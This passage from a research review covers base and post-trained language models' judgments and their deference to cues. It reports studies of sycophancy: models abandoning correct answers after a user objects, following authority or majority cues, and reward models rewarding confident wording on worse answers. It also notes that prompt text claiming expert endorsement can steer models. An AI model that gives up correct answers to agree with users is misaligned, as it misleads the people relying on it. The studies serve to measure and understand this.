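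Farquhar and colleagues tried this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, although they may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same weakness, because a model of internet text needs to represent the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs can be consistent.

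Wen and colleagues reply that CCS had this problem because it relied on logical consistency alone, and that mutual predictability solves it. ICM was more accurate than CCS, by 10 points on GSM8K, 15 on Alpaca and 28 on TruthfulQA. But those datasets don't include a character like Alice. If every label repeated her opinion, a model could predict each one from the others almost perfectly and the labels would never contradict each other, so ICM would give them an excellent score. Mutual predictability rules out arbitrary labellings, but it doesn't favour the truth over the views of a prominent character.

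The later stress tests mostly support Farquhar and colleagues. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 base models, using the less resource-intensive feedback method in place of ICM. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

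The researchers asked whether statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, were accurate. All the methods except one family of probes gave labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The stand-in for ICM did better on a set of news comments, where the question was which comments were sexually explicit. Its labels matched explicitness more closely than toxicity, while the other methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The wording of a question can therefore steer a verdict away from the most prominent feature, but not reliably.

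Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively right answer. The methods were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics, so a confident verdict from a base model is not evidence that the question has a correct answer.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, treat the many voices in a base model as an advantage. They named a group in the prompt, such as the people of a country or the supporters of an American party, and used ICM to work out how that group would answer. They then gave these labels as examples to an instruction-tuned model and tested it on new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, the examples worked as well as the groups' real answers:

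| Accuracy (%) | ICM's labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions by country | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Opinions by US party | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Preferred style of reply | 78.7 | 79.2 |

Coherence itself mattered. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the labels to be less coherent but equally accurate, accuracy on both opinion surveys fell by about eight points. The method did not clearly help predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made those for Brazil worse. With the small OLMo-3 7B, it did more harm than good on three of four datasets.

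So one base model can produce several coherent sets of verdicts, depending on whom the prompt describes. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues predicted. A description of "the base model's taste" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the prompt. When the prompt names nobody, ICM returns whichever set of judgments the wording makes most salient, and the method does not identify whose judgments they are.

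### Moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM to draw moral verdicts from four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On everyday claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, its labels agreed with crowdworkers at least 81% of the time. The smallest Llama model did only slightly better than chance when asked directly, and the chat versions of all four models also did worse than ICM.

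The gains depended on the kind of moral question. For commonsense judgments about whether an action was clearly wrong, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral 7B. When the models judged which of two experiences was more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% in Llama and from 49% to 60% in Mistral. The commonsense questions came from English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. High accuracy therefore means agreement with those people, and pretraining text also contains plenty of writing like theirs.

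Alizadeh and colleagues also tested claims about human rights for 213 social groups, counting an error whenever a model failed to affirm a right. The base models made errors on 12.0% of claims, the chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. These figures may overstate how much ICM reduces bias, because the test favours it. The correct label for a given right is the same for every group, and mutual predictability rewards giving similar claims the same label. Many of the claims also describe the world as it is, so a model that denies that people in North Korea enjoy a certain right is marked wrong for what may be an accurate answer. All the models made fewer errors when the claims described what people *should* have.

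These verdicts can also serve as training data. A reward model that started from ICM's labels judged new moral claims with 71–75% accuracy, close to that of one trained on human labels.

### Comparing is easier than grading

ICM needs only one true-or-false token per claim. Many evaluations require more, such as a score from 0 to 10 on each item of a written rubric. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B couldn't do this. The researchers compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, using 24 criteria for each of three kinds of text: academic papers, public comments on proposed US regulations, and short stories from Reddit.

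The Llama base model gave only scores of 0 or 10. The tuned version was hardly more discriminating, since it gave the same score on 67% to 95% of its calls, depending on the task. For Gemma, the researchers calculated a finer score from the probabilities of the possible answers, then checked how often a real text scored higher than a jumble of words. They required 80%:

| Real text scored above jumbled text (%) | Gemma base | Gemma tuned |
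|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 75 | 99.9 |
| Comments on regulations | 47 | 81 |
| Short stories | 63 | 100 |

Rewriting the instructions for each judge didn't remove the problem, so Spangher and colleagues don't treat the difference between the base and tuned models as a measure of what post-training taught about good writing. The tuned model may have learned more about quality, or it may only have learned how to apply a rubric.

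Base models do much better when they compare two texts than when they have to produce a score. The smaller models that Nik Khah and Bahreini used almost always passed a similar check with scrambled stories by comparing texts. Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation also cancels any fixed preference for "A" or "B". Rubric scores have no such correction, so a model that tends to give 10s will give them to both good and bad texts.

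Even in comparisons, the base models' judgment was limited. No judge, before or after post-training, picked a story that answered the prompt over one written for a different prompt more than 70% of the time. Post-trained models follow a rubric more readily, but their verdicts can depend more on which answer comes first. When judges were asked which story was more creative, the average change in their probability when the stories swapped places rose after post-training from 0.15 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 in Zephyr.

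## Authority, confident wording and popular belief: experiments that insert a cue

When a prompt gave Alice's opinion of a film, unsupervised probes often learned to predict that opinion. Researchers can measure such influence directly by inserting a cue, such as a sentence that credits an answer to a professor, states it firmly or reports that everyone else chose it. Yao and colleagues tested base models and their post-trained versions this way and found two behaviours that seem to have different origins. *Deference*, in which an answer moves toward a claim in the prompt, appeared in every base model they tested. *Capitulation*, in which a model gives up an answer it has already stated because the user objects without evidence, appeared mostly after post-training.

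### One added sentence

The 13 checkpoints each have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from five lineages. OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 have a checkpoint for each main stage of post-training, while Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral have only a base and a released version. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base, so there are four base models. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA, the science set ARC-Challenge, and a two-option set from earlier research on sycophancy.

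Yao and colleagues wrote 40 sentences that each name an answer option. Each sentence came from the user, a professor, a stranger or a note found on a desk. The wording ranged from "might be" to "I insist", and some sentences added that the speaker is nearly always wrong about such things. The researchers put each sentence before the question, once naming the right option and once a wrong one. The main results are for sentences that name a wrong option, added to questions the model answered correctly without them.

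Some invented numbers show how gap, push and flip fit together. The right answer is C, and the added sentence is "I think the answer is B":

| | Probability of C | Probability of B | Gap (log-odds of C over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain question | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Base model, with the sentence | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| Post-trained model, plain question | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Post-trained model, with the sentence | 0.95 | 0.043 | 3.1 |

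The push, or the fall in the gap, is 1.5 in both models, so the odds move toward B by a factor of about 4.4. Only the base model switches to B, because only its original gap was smaller than 1.5.

The real models behaved much like this. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions by the size of the original gap. Within a model, the gap grew several-fold across these groups, but the push from "I think the answer is B" varied by at most a factor of two or three. The models therefore flipped often when the gap was small and rarely when it was large. The released models typically gave their own answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. They flipped less than their base versions mainly because their gaps were larger.

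### How base models rank sources

Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences by their average push and singled out ten comparisons. The usual direction of each was:

| Larger push | Smaller push |
|---|---|
| User insists | User says it "might be" |
| User is "quite sure" | User says it "might be" |
| User insists | Professor insisted |
| User insists | Professor said |
| Professor said | Professor insisted |
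| Stranger said | Stranger insisted |
| Professor said | Stranger who is usually wrong said |
| Professor said | Bare mention of the option |
| User thinks | Bare mention of the option |
| "The answer is B" | Bare mention of the option |

Ten comparisons across five lineages and four datasets make 200 cases. In 196 of them, the comparison had the same direction in the base model and its released descendant. Seven of the ten comparisons matched every time. The cases aren't independent, since two lineages share a base model and each model appears with all four datasets. Still, so many directions would be unlikely to match if post-training had created the ranking.

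The differences in this ranking are small in base models, though. A bare mention, such as "One of the listed options is B", names an option without claiming that it is correct. It had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the user's insistence. Much of the effect is therefore priming, in which a model that has just read "B" gives "B" a higher probability. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's opinion added about one unit of log-odds beyond the effect of a bare mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The stranger who is usually wrong had about the same effect as a bare mention.

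Post-training raised the effects of the professor and user cues to between two and four units above the floor in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a difference that multiplies the odds by roughly 7 to 55. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, both effects ended up close to their base-model levels. After post-training, the models in every lineage began to discount the unreliable stranger slightly.

The user's "I insist the answer is B" moved the models more than any other sentence. But when a professor or a stranger gave the answer, "insisted" moved them less than "said". One possible reason is that writers tend to use "insisted" when someone else disagrees, so the verb implies that the claim is disputed. "I insist" may read more like an instruction. The experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation.

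Larger models gave the professor more weight relative to the user. In the Llama 3.1 base models, the user's lead over the professor shrank from 0.75 units at 8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 70 billion. In the Qwen2.5 base models, a 0.5-unit lead for the user at 7 billion parameters became a 0.5-unit lead for the professor at 72 billion. Size did little to increase firmness, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter Instruct version. The order of the top two sources also depended on the format. When the researchers labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" for OLMo-2's base model, the professor overtook the user.

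Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They used seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, distracting facts and a fake earlier answer by the assistant. In four of five model families, the base model switched from the right answer to the cued one only 0.2% to 4% as often as the instruct version. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the instruct version.

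Firmness can't explain this result, because base models have smaller leads and should flip more easily. The comparison uses counts of flips, which may be part of the explanation, since a base model that answers few questions correctly in the test's format has few correct answers to lose. In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the base model instead flipped about one and a half times as often as the instruct version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier instruct models to filter and write some of the pretraining data, which may have contributed. The two teams' disagreement is part of a wider dispute over when models develop the tendency to agree with the user.

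### Experts, friends and other models

Studies of post-trained models find that an expert's label can have a very large effect. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on mathematics, law and medical exam questions. After each question they added a line in which a person at one of four levels of expertise endorsed an answer. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which scored 54.3% on a medical exam without any endorsement. These are the changes in its accuracy, in percentage points:

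| Who endorsed the answer | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Accuracy fell further when the first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one. The model seems to have treated a beginner's support as a sign that an answer was wrong. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern on this exam. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the DeepSeek model also became more confident, with its probabilities more concentrated on one option.

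Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. Their method doesn't really test this, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters and never let the models write out their reasoning. On the mathematics questions, several models scored close to chance under these conditions, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change.

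Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared experts with friends and with other language models. They told four post-trained models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, that one, three, five or nine of these sources had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. A coin flip decided whether that answer was right. With nine sources, the models ended up giving the wrong endorsed answer this often:

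| | Nine experts (%) | Nine language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Moral judgment | 63.9 | 38.7 |

Friends had about the same influence as language models. The figures overstate the influence of endorsements, because the tested models would have got some of the questions wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, their error rate without any endorsement was 10% to 12%, so endorsement by nine language models raised it by only about five percentage points, and endorsement by nine experts by about 25.

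In a second experiment, a human and a language model disagreed. The tested models seldom changed their answer. When they did, they moved toward the human 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, depending on the task, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

As Yao and colleagues point out, neither study included base models, so the results cannot show whether post-training created the deference to experts or amplified an existing tendency. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats deference to a source and agreement with the user as separate effects. It compares a note citing a "verified source" with a user who claims to be an expert. Those prompts differ in wording and position as well as in speaker, so the study adds controls for both.

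### Giving up an answer in conversation

To measure capitulation, Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then sent a second message. In one version, the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This test excludes OLMo-2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

The other three base models mostly kept their answers. On MMLU they abandoned at most 20% of correct answers at every level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5's base model abandoned more of its less firmly held ones. They abandoned almost none of the firmest fifth. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. But on the two-option questions, base models abandoned their answers too.

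Capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage it was highest at that stage and fell after training on preference labels (DPO), whereas in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the post-trained models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct switched from firmly held answers almost as often as from loosely held ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct switched from nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, and it switched from those firmest answers less often than its base model did.

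This second message also affected base models. Llama 3.1's base version changed about half of its answers, regardless of how firmly it had held them. Yao and colleagues call it *compliance* when a model responds equally whether its answer was loosely or firmly held, because evidence should have more effect on a loosely held answer. By that definition, at least one base model already showed some compliance, even though it mostly kept its answers after a bare objection.

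These results come from short exchanges in which each answer is a single letter. A model that works through a problem before answering may respond differently to an objection, especially if its reasoning is still in the conversation.

### Popular belief

A model can absorb popular errors from its training text without any cue in the prompt. Yao and colleagues also asked the questions from TruthfulQA, the 2022 benchmark of common misconceptions, without an added sentence:

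| Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | Base | Released |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 38 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 58 |
| Tülu 3 8B (same base) | 41 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 68 |

Outside the Qwen family, the base models chose a false answer about 60% of the time, although they got 56% to 64% of MMLU questions right. One would expect this of a model that predicts what people write. But popularity may not have caused the errors, since the questions may also be difficult for other reasons. Post-training improved scores in every lineage, but by very different amounts for the two recipes that started from Llama 3.1's base.

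Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested popularity as a cue in *Conformity in Large Language Models* by adapting Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing a group do so. The prompt was a conversation in which up to nine participants chose the same wrong answer before the model's turn. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Mistral on factual questions that each model had answered correctly on its own.

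All of the models conformed to some extent. The base versions conformed more than the tuned ones, by a wide margin for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and a small margin for the other two. When the participants gave varied wrong answers, the tuned Llama model's accuracy hardly fell, so the conversation format alone didn't explain the conformity. Llama also conformed more in subjects where its accuracy was low.

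Zhu and colleagues measured whether models changed their answers, so the tuned models may have conformed less because they held their initial answers more firmly. The data suggest this, since a model was initially more confident on the questions where it never conformed.

It is also unclear how much of this is deference to a majority. A prompt in which every participant says "I choose B" is a repeating pattern, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the repeated answers with a single sentence saying that everyone had chosen B, conformity fell, although the majority was just as large. Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer also reduced conformity.

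Later work supports the role of repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models conflicting information from invented sources and found that they preferred some types of source to others. Repeating a less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that the size and make-up of a majority both matter, but by different amounts in different models.

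### Confident wording

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), the earliest detailed study of confident wording, tested four base GPT-3 models, from Ada to Davinci, and two post-trained models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. It inserted one of 50 phrases between a trivia question and the model's answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's...". The phrase didn't name an answer, so the experiment measured how confident wording affects the answer a model generates.

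Averaged over four sets of questions, Davinci was right 40% of the time after phrases that expressed certainty and 47% after phrases that expressed doubt. On one set, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy fell most with verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "realize". On questions about capital cities, accuracy fell to 14% after "We realize it's" but was 100% after many other phrases. The other models were also more accurate after expressions of doubt, except the smallest, Ada, which did slightly better after expressions of certainty.

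Naming a source tended to improve accuracy. On one question set, adding "Online says it's" to the prompt gave 66% accuracy, compared with 63% for the plain question, even though nobody had looked anything up.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, an open pretraining corpus. In its Stack Exchange posts, phrases like "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Phrases like "It could be" were more common in answers, at 436 per million words compared with 222 in questions. People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who can help often soften their corrections to be polite. A model that imitates this text may associate doubt with the person who has the answer. This explanation fits the figures, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the training text.

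Their work on percentages supports this. Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase expressed 70% to 90% certainty and dropped at 100%. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", writers used it to express complete certainty in only three, and many contained phrases like "I'm not 100% sure".

Later experiments attached confident wording to a specific claim, which usually made the claim more persuasive. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models conformed more when the other participants in a conversation sounded confident. Hesitant participants reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2. Yao and colleagues found that stronger wording increased the influence of the user's claim in base models as well. These results are compatible with the GPT-3 study, because a model may give worse answers after "I'm certain it's" and still follow a user who says "I'm certain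 it's B".

### When deference is a bias

People rightly give more weight to a professor than to a stranger, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily biased. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much weight is appropriate. In log-odds, the ideal push toward B is

$$\text{ideal push} = \log \frac{P(\text{speaker names B} \mid \text{B is right})}{P(\text{speaker names B} \mid \text{C is right})}$$

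where C is the answer the listener held before. Suppose a professor is right on 90% of questions with four options, and the errors are spread evenly over the other three. The professor names B with probability 0.9 if B is right and 0.033 if C is right. The ratio is 27 and the ideal push is 3.3. For somebody who picks at random, it is zero. For somebody who is right only 5% of the time, it is −1.8, so the listener should move *away* from B.

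By this standard, it is reasonable for a professor to have the larger effect. It is also reasonable for the effect to be about the same whether the model held its answer loosely or firmly, because a given piece of evidence always adds the same amount to the log-odds. If professors are as accurate as in this example, the one-unit shift that base models made for a professor was too small.

The models' response to worthless claims is harder to justify. Merely mentioning an option is no evidence for it, yet it moved every model toward that option. A claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong is evidence against the named option, but none of the sentences pushed the models away from it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly reports that the language model it tested didn't adjust its confidence properly when evidence was unreliable.

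Compliance in conversation is even further from the ideal. In a chat format, Mistral Instruct's typical lead over its second choice was at least 14 units, or odds of more than a million to one. Yet it gave up nearly all of its firmest correct answers when the user replied "I think the answer is B". If those probabilities were real degrees of belief, the user's opinion would have to be evidence stronger than a million to one.

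The case of the nine experts is less clear. Psychologists distinguish *informational* influence, where other people's answers serve as evidence, from *normative* influence, which is pressure to fit in. Bajaj and Tiganj argue that a model faces no social penalty for disagreeing, so they interpret its deference as either a learned rule that experts are good evidence or a learned habit of complying with such cues. The experts in their prompts were right only half the time, but a model given one prompt at a time had no way to detect that.

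Attributing a wrong reading comprehension answer to nine experts produced an average push of 8.0 in Llama 3.3 70B. One expert who is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would justify a push of 2.2, and nine who err independently would justify almost 20. Real experts often make the same mistakes, so the right figure is somewhere in between, and 8.0 isn't obviously excessive. But anyone who can write to the prompt can type "nine experts", and the model can't check who is speaking, so deference that would be sensible toward real experts becomes a weakness.

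### Being moved by a claim and rating it as better

All these experiments measure whether a claim changes the model's answer. Preference training depends on ratings, and a model could follow a professor's claim without rating the professor's text as better written, better argued or more helpful.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave chat models two web passages with opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage each model's answer followed. They also asked how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings barely predicted which passage the answer followed.

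Relevance to the question did predict which passage won. A passage won clearly more often when it began with "The following text is about the question" and the question itself. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had no effect or a slightly negative one. This does not necessarily conflict with the later results on authority, because a reference inside a long passage is a much weaker cue than a sentence in which a professor names the answer. Wan and colleagues did not test any base models.

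Models' ratings can even contradict their behaviour. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they had to bet on one or the other after seeing evidence of how each performed, they favoured the algorithm. They also picked the stronger performer more often when it was an algorithm, whereas a rational agent would do so equally often in both cases.

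The clearest evidence about ratings comes from reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a standard test and added a line stating a random level of confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then compared the ratings each answer received with high confidence and with low. Both an ordinary reward model and a DPO model used as an implicit reward model consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low, both models rated the worse answer higher much more often.

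Preference training seems to pass this on. In two model families, the model stated higher confidence after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. This didn't always make its confidence less accurate. For Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons (six question sets, each asked in two ways), often because accuracy had risen.

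Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *r̄* is a running average of such scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 from an answer that scores one point below it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the method cut the mismatch for Llama 3 from 17 points to 5 when the model answered directly, with slightly higher accuracy. The method depends on the reward model scoring good answers above bad ones, so a false answer that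 scores well still gets a bonus for confidence.

It is unclear why the reward models favour high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models probably didn't learn to favour "Confidence: 9" from labels on such statements. They may have generalised from raters' preference for assured prose, or the underlying language model may already have associated high confidence with good answers. The experiment included no base models and didn't compare reward models trained on the same labels from different starting points, so it can't separate the two explanations.

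## Agreement with the user, followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Agreement with the user is easier to trace than the preference for confident wording, because several studies have followed it through published checkpoints. In 2022, before those checkpoints were published, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported strong sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained. Each test question began with an invented user's biography that made the user's views on politics, philosophy or language-processing research clear. The prompt labelled the turns "Human" and "Assistant", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The larger pretrained models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's view, and reinforcement learning had little effect on this.

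An independent rerun in 2023 gave a very different result. On the questions about language-processing research, two OpenAI base models, davinci and davinci-002, gave the answer that agreed with the user an average probability of about 54%, where 50% would mean no preference. Two post-trained OpenAI models were above 90%. The rerun had omitted a phrase that came just before the answer in the original prompt, but restoring it changed the base models' results by only a few percentage points.

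People offered several explanations. Perez and colleagues thought that web forums contain many conversations between people who already agree. Other forums consist mostly of arguments, so the two companies' training text may have differed. A prompt with only the labels "Human" and "Assistant" also doesn't specify what sort of assistant is speaking, so a base model averages over all the plausible sorts. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had already tuned its "pretrained" models to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez denied this. Outsiders couldn't inspect either company's training text, so the question remained unresolved.

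Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data in terms of 23 features, then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

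In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a stranger's belief, so the experiment can't test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own prompts.

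Preference training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to what users said they liked, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the poem mistakes became less common as the number of answers increased. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that pretraining and SFT also contributed. All these findings concern models from 2022 and 2023.

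### Planted verdicts and a neutral turn

Haonan Huang and Chengkun Cai published the most detailed history so far, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, in October 2026. It covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Huang and Cai write the first answer in each conversation themselves, because early checkpoints can barely answer a question and objecting to each checkpoint's own answer would mean testing every checkpoint on a different conversation.

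Each trial begins with a short first-person story, such as one about somebody who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the act was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers then plant a verdict as the assistant's reply, and they run every story twice, once with each verdict. Next the user speaks again, in one of three ways:

- A *stated opinion* names a verdict, as in "I'm fairly confident this was acceptable".
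- A *bare challenge* names none, as in "Are you sure?"
- A *neutral turn* applies no pressure. The user only mentions having looked at the question again this evening.

Finally, the user asks for the verdict again, and the researchers read the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable". They use 240 stories, plus 240 factual claims at selected checkpoints.

The neutral turn is there because models often drop a planted verdict for no reason at all. At the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, a member of the Olmo 3 family, 46% of planted verdicts flipped after the neutral line. A study without this control would have counted those flips as sycophancy. Huang and Cai subtract them. Their measure of capitulation is

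$$S_{\text{op}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

where *r* is the planted verdict, and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from it after an opposing opinion or after the neutral line. Zero means that the opinion added nothing. They measure deference separately, by comparing the second verdict when the user says "wrong" with the second verdict when the user says "acceptable".

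Half of the opinions use a negation, such as "not acceptable". This controls for the priming that Yao and colleagues found, where mentioning an option makes it more likely. If a model only repeated the last verdict word in its input, it would shift away from the user's view on the negated opinions, which would roughly cancel its shifts on the others.

### How much models yield

In most lineages, both deference and capitulation were present before post-training, though they appeared at different points. The clearest jump came in OLMo-3 7B, where capitulation was 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage. It rose to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, which added data that included instructions.

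Part of that rise comes from a drop in flips after the neutral line, which serves as the control. The published figures imply that these flips fell from 46% of planted verdicts before mid-training to roughly a third after those 2,000 steps, while flips after opposing opinions rose from about 70% to 91%.

Deference in a single message, with no earlier answer to defend, was already large and hardly changed during those steps. Before training on the instruction data began, switching the user's stated opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the model's probability of "wrong" by about two thirds. The model had apparently learned from ordinary web text alone to follow an opinion stated at the start. In mid-training, it seems to have picked up the habit of siding with the user against what the assistant has just said.

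Instruction data doesn't explain the pattern in every lineage. Apertus v1 8B, a multilingual open model, also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix, but its capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 with no lasting trend. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT and reached 0.30 in the released model. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first published checkpoint and showed no sustained trend over the next 52. Huang and Cai note that the data, training objective and length of training often change together, so they can identify when a change happened but not which of these caused it. The evidence for the OLMo-3 jump also comes from only one prompt format, with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the official chat format.

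Post-training raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change from the base model to the released one was 0.11. In OLMo-3 7B, the recipe for the ordinary assistant, Instruct, lowered capitulation, while the recipe for the reasoning model, Think, raised it. These results are inconsistent with a general claim that preference training makes models sycophantic, or that it cures them of sycophancy.

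On the same test, the OLMo-3 7B base model scored 0.54 and the Apertus 8B base model scored 0.10. Base models can therefore differ widely, and the old dispute may have arisen simply because Anthropic's and OpenAI's differed too.

### Which questions they yield on

Two models can yield to a user's opinion equally often on average but on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's own Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. After an opposing opinion about the peanut cookies, the probability of flipping the planted verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Instruct.

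Huang and Cai call the list of a model's pressure effects on all 240 items its *item map*, and they ask how early in training one could have predicted the released model's map. The difficulty is that some questions are shaky for nearly every model. Two maps could agree just because both models are unsure about the same stories. The researchers therefore first predict the released model's map from how an earlier checkpoint answers *without* pressure. They then add that checkpoint's own map as a second predictor and see how much of the remaining error it removes:

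$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with unpressured answers and map}}{\text{error with unpressured answers only}}$$

The errors are squared errors on questions held out from the fit. If predicting from the unpressured answers alone gives an error of 100 and adding the map reduces it to 15, *I* is 0.85. *I* is zero if the map leaves the error unchanged and negative if the map increases it.

These are the results for the moral stories, as the percentage of remaining error removed. A *sibling* is a model trained from the same base with a different post-training recipe, and DPO is the preference stage:

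| Released model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 15 | 46 | 92 | 11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 9 | 92 | 93 | 14 |
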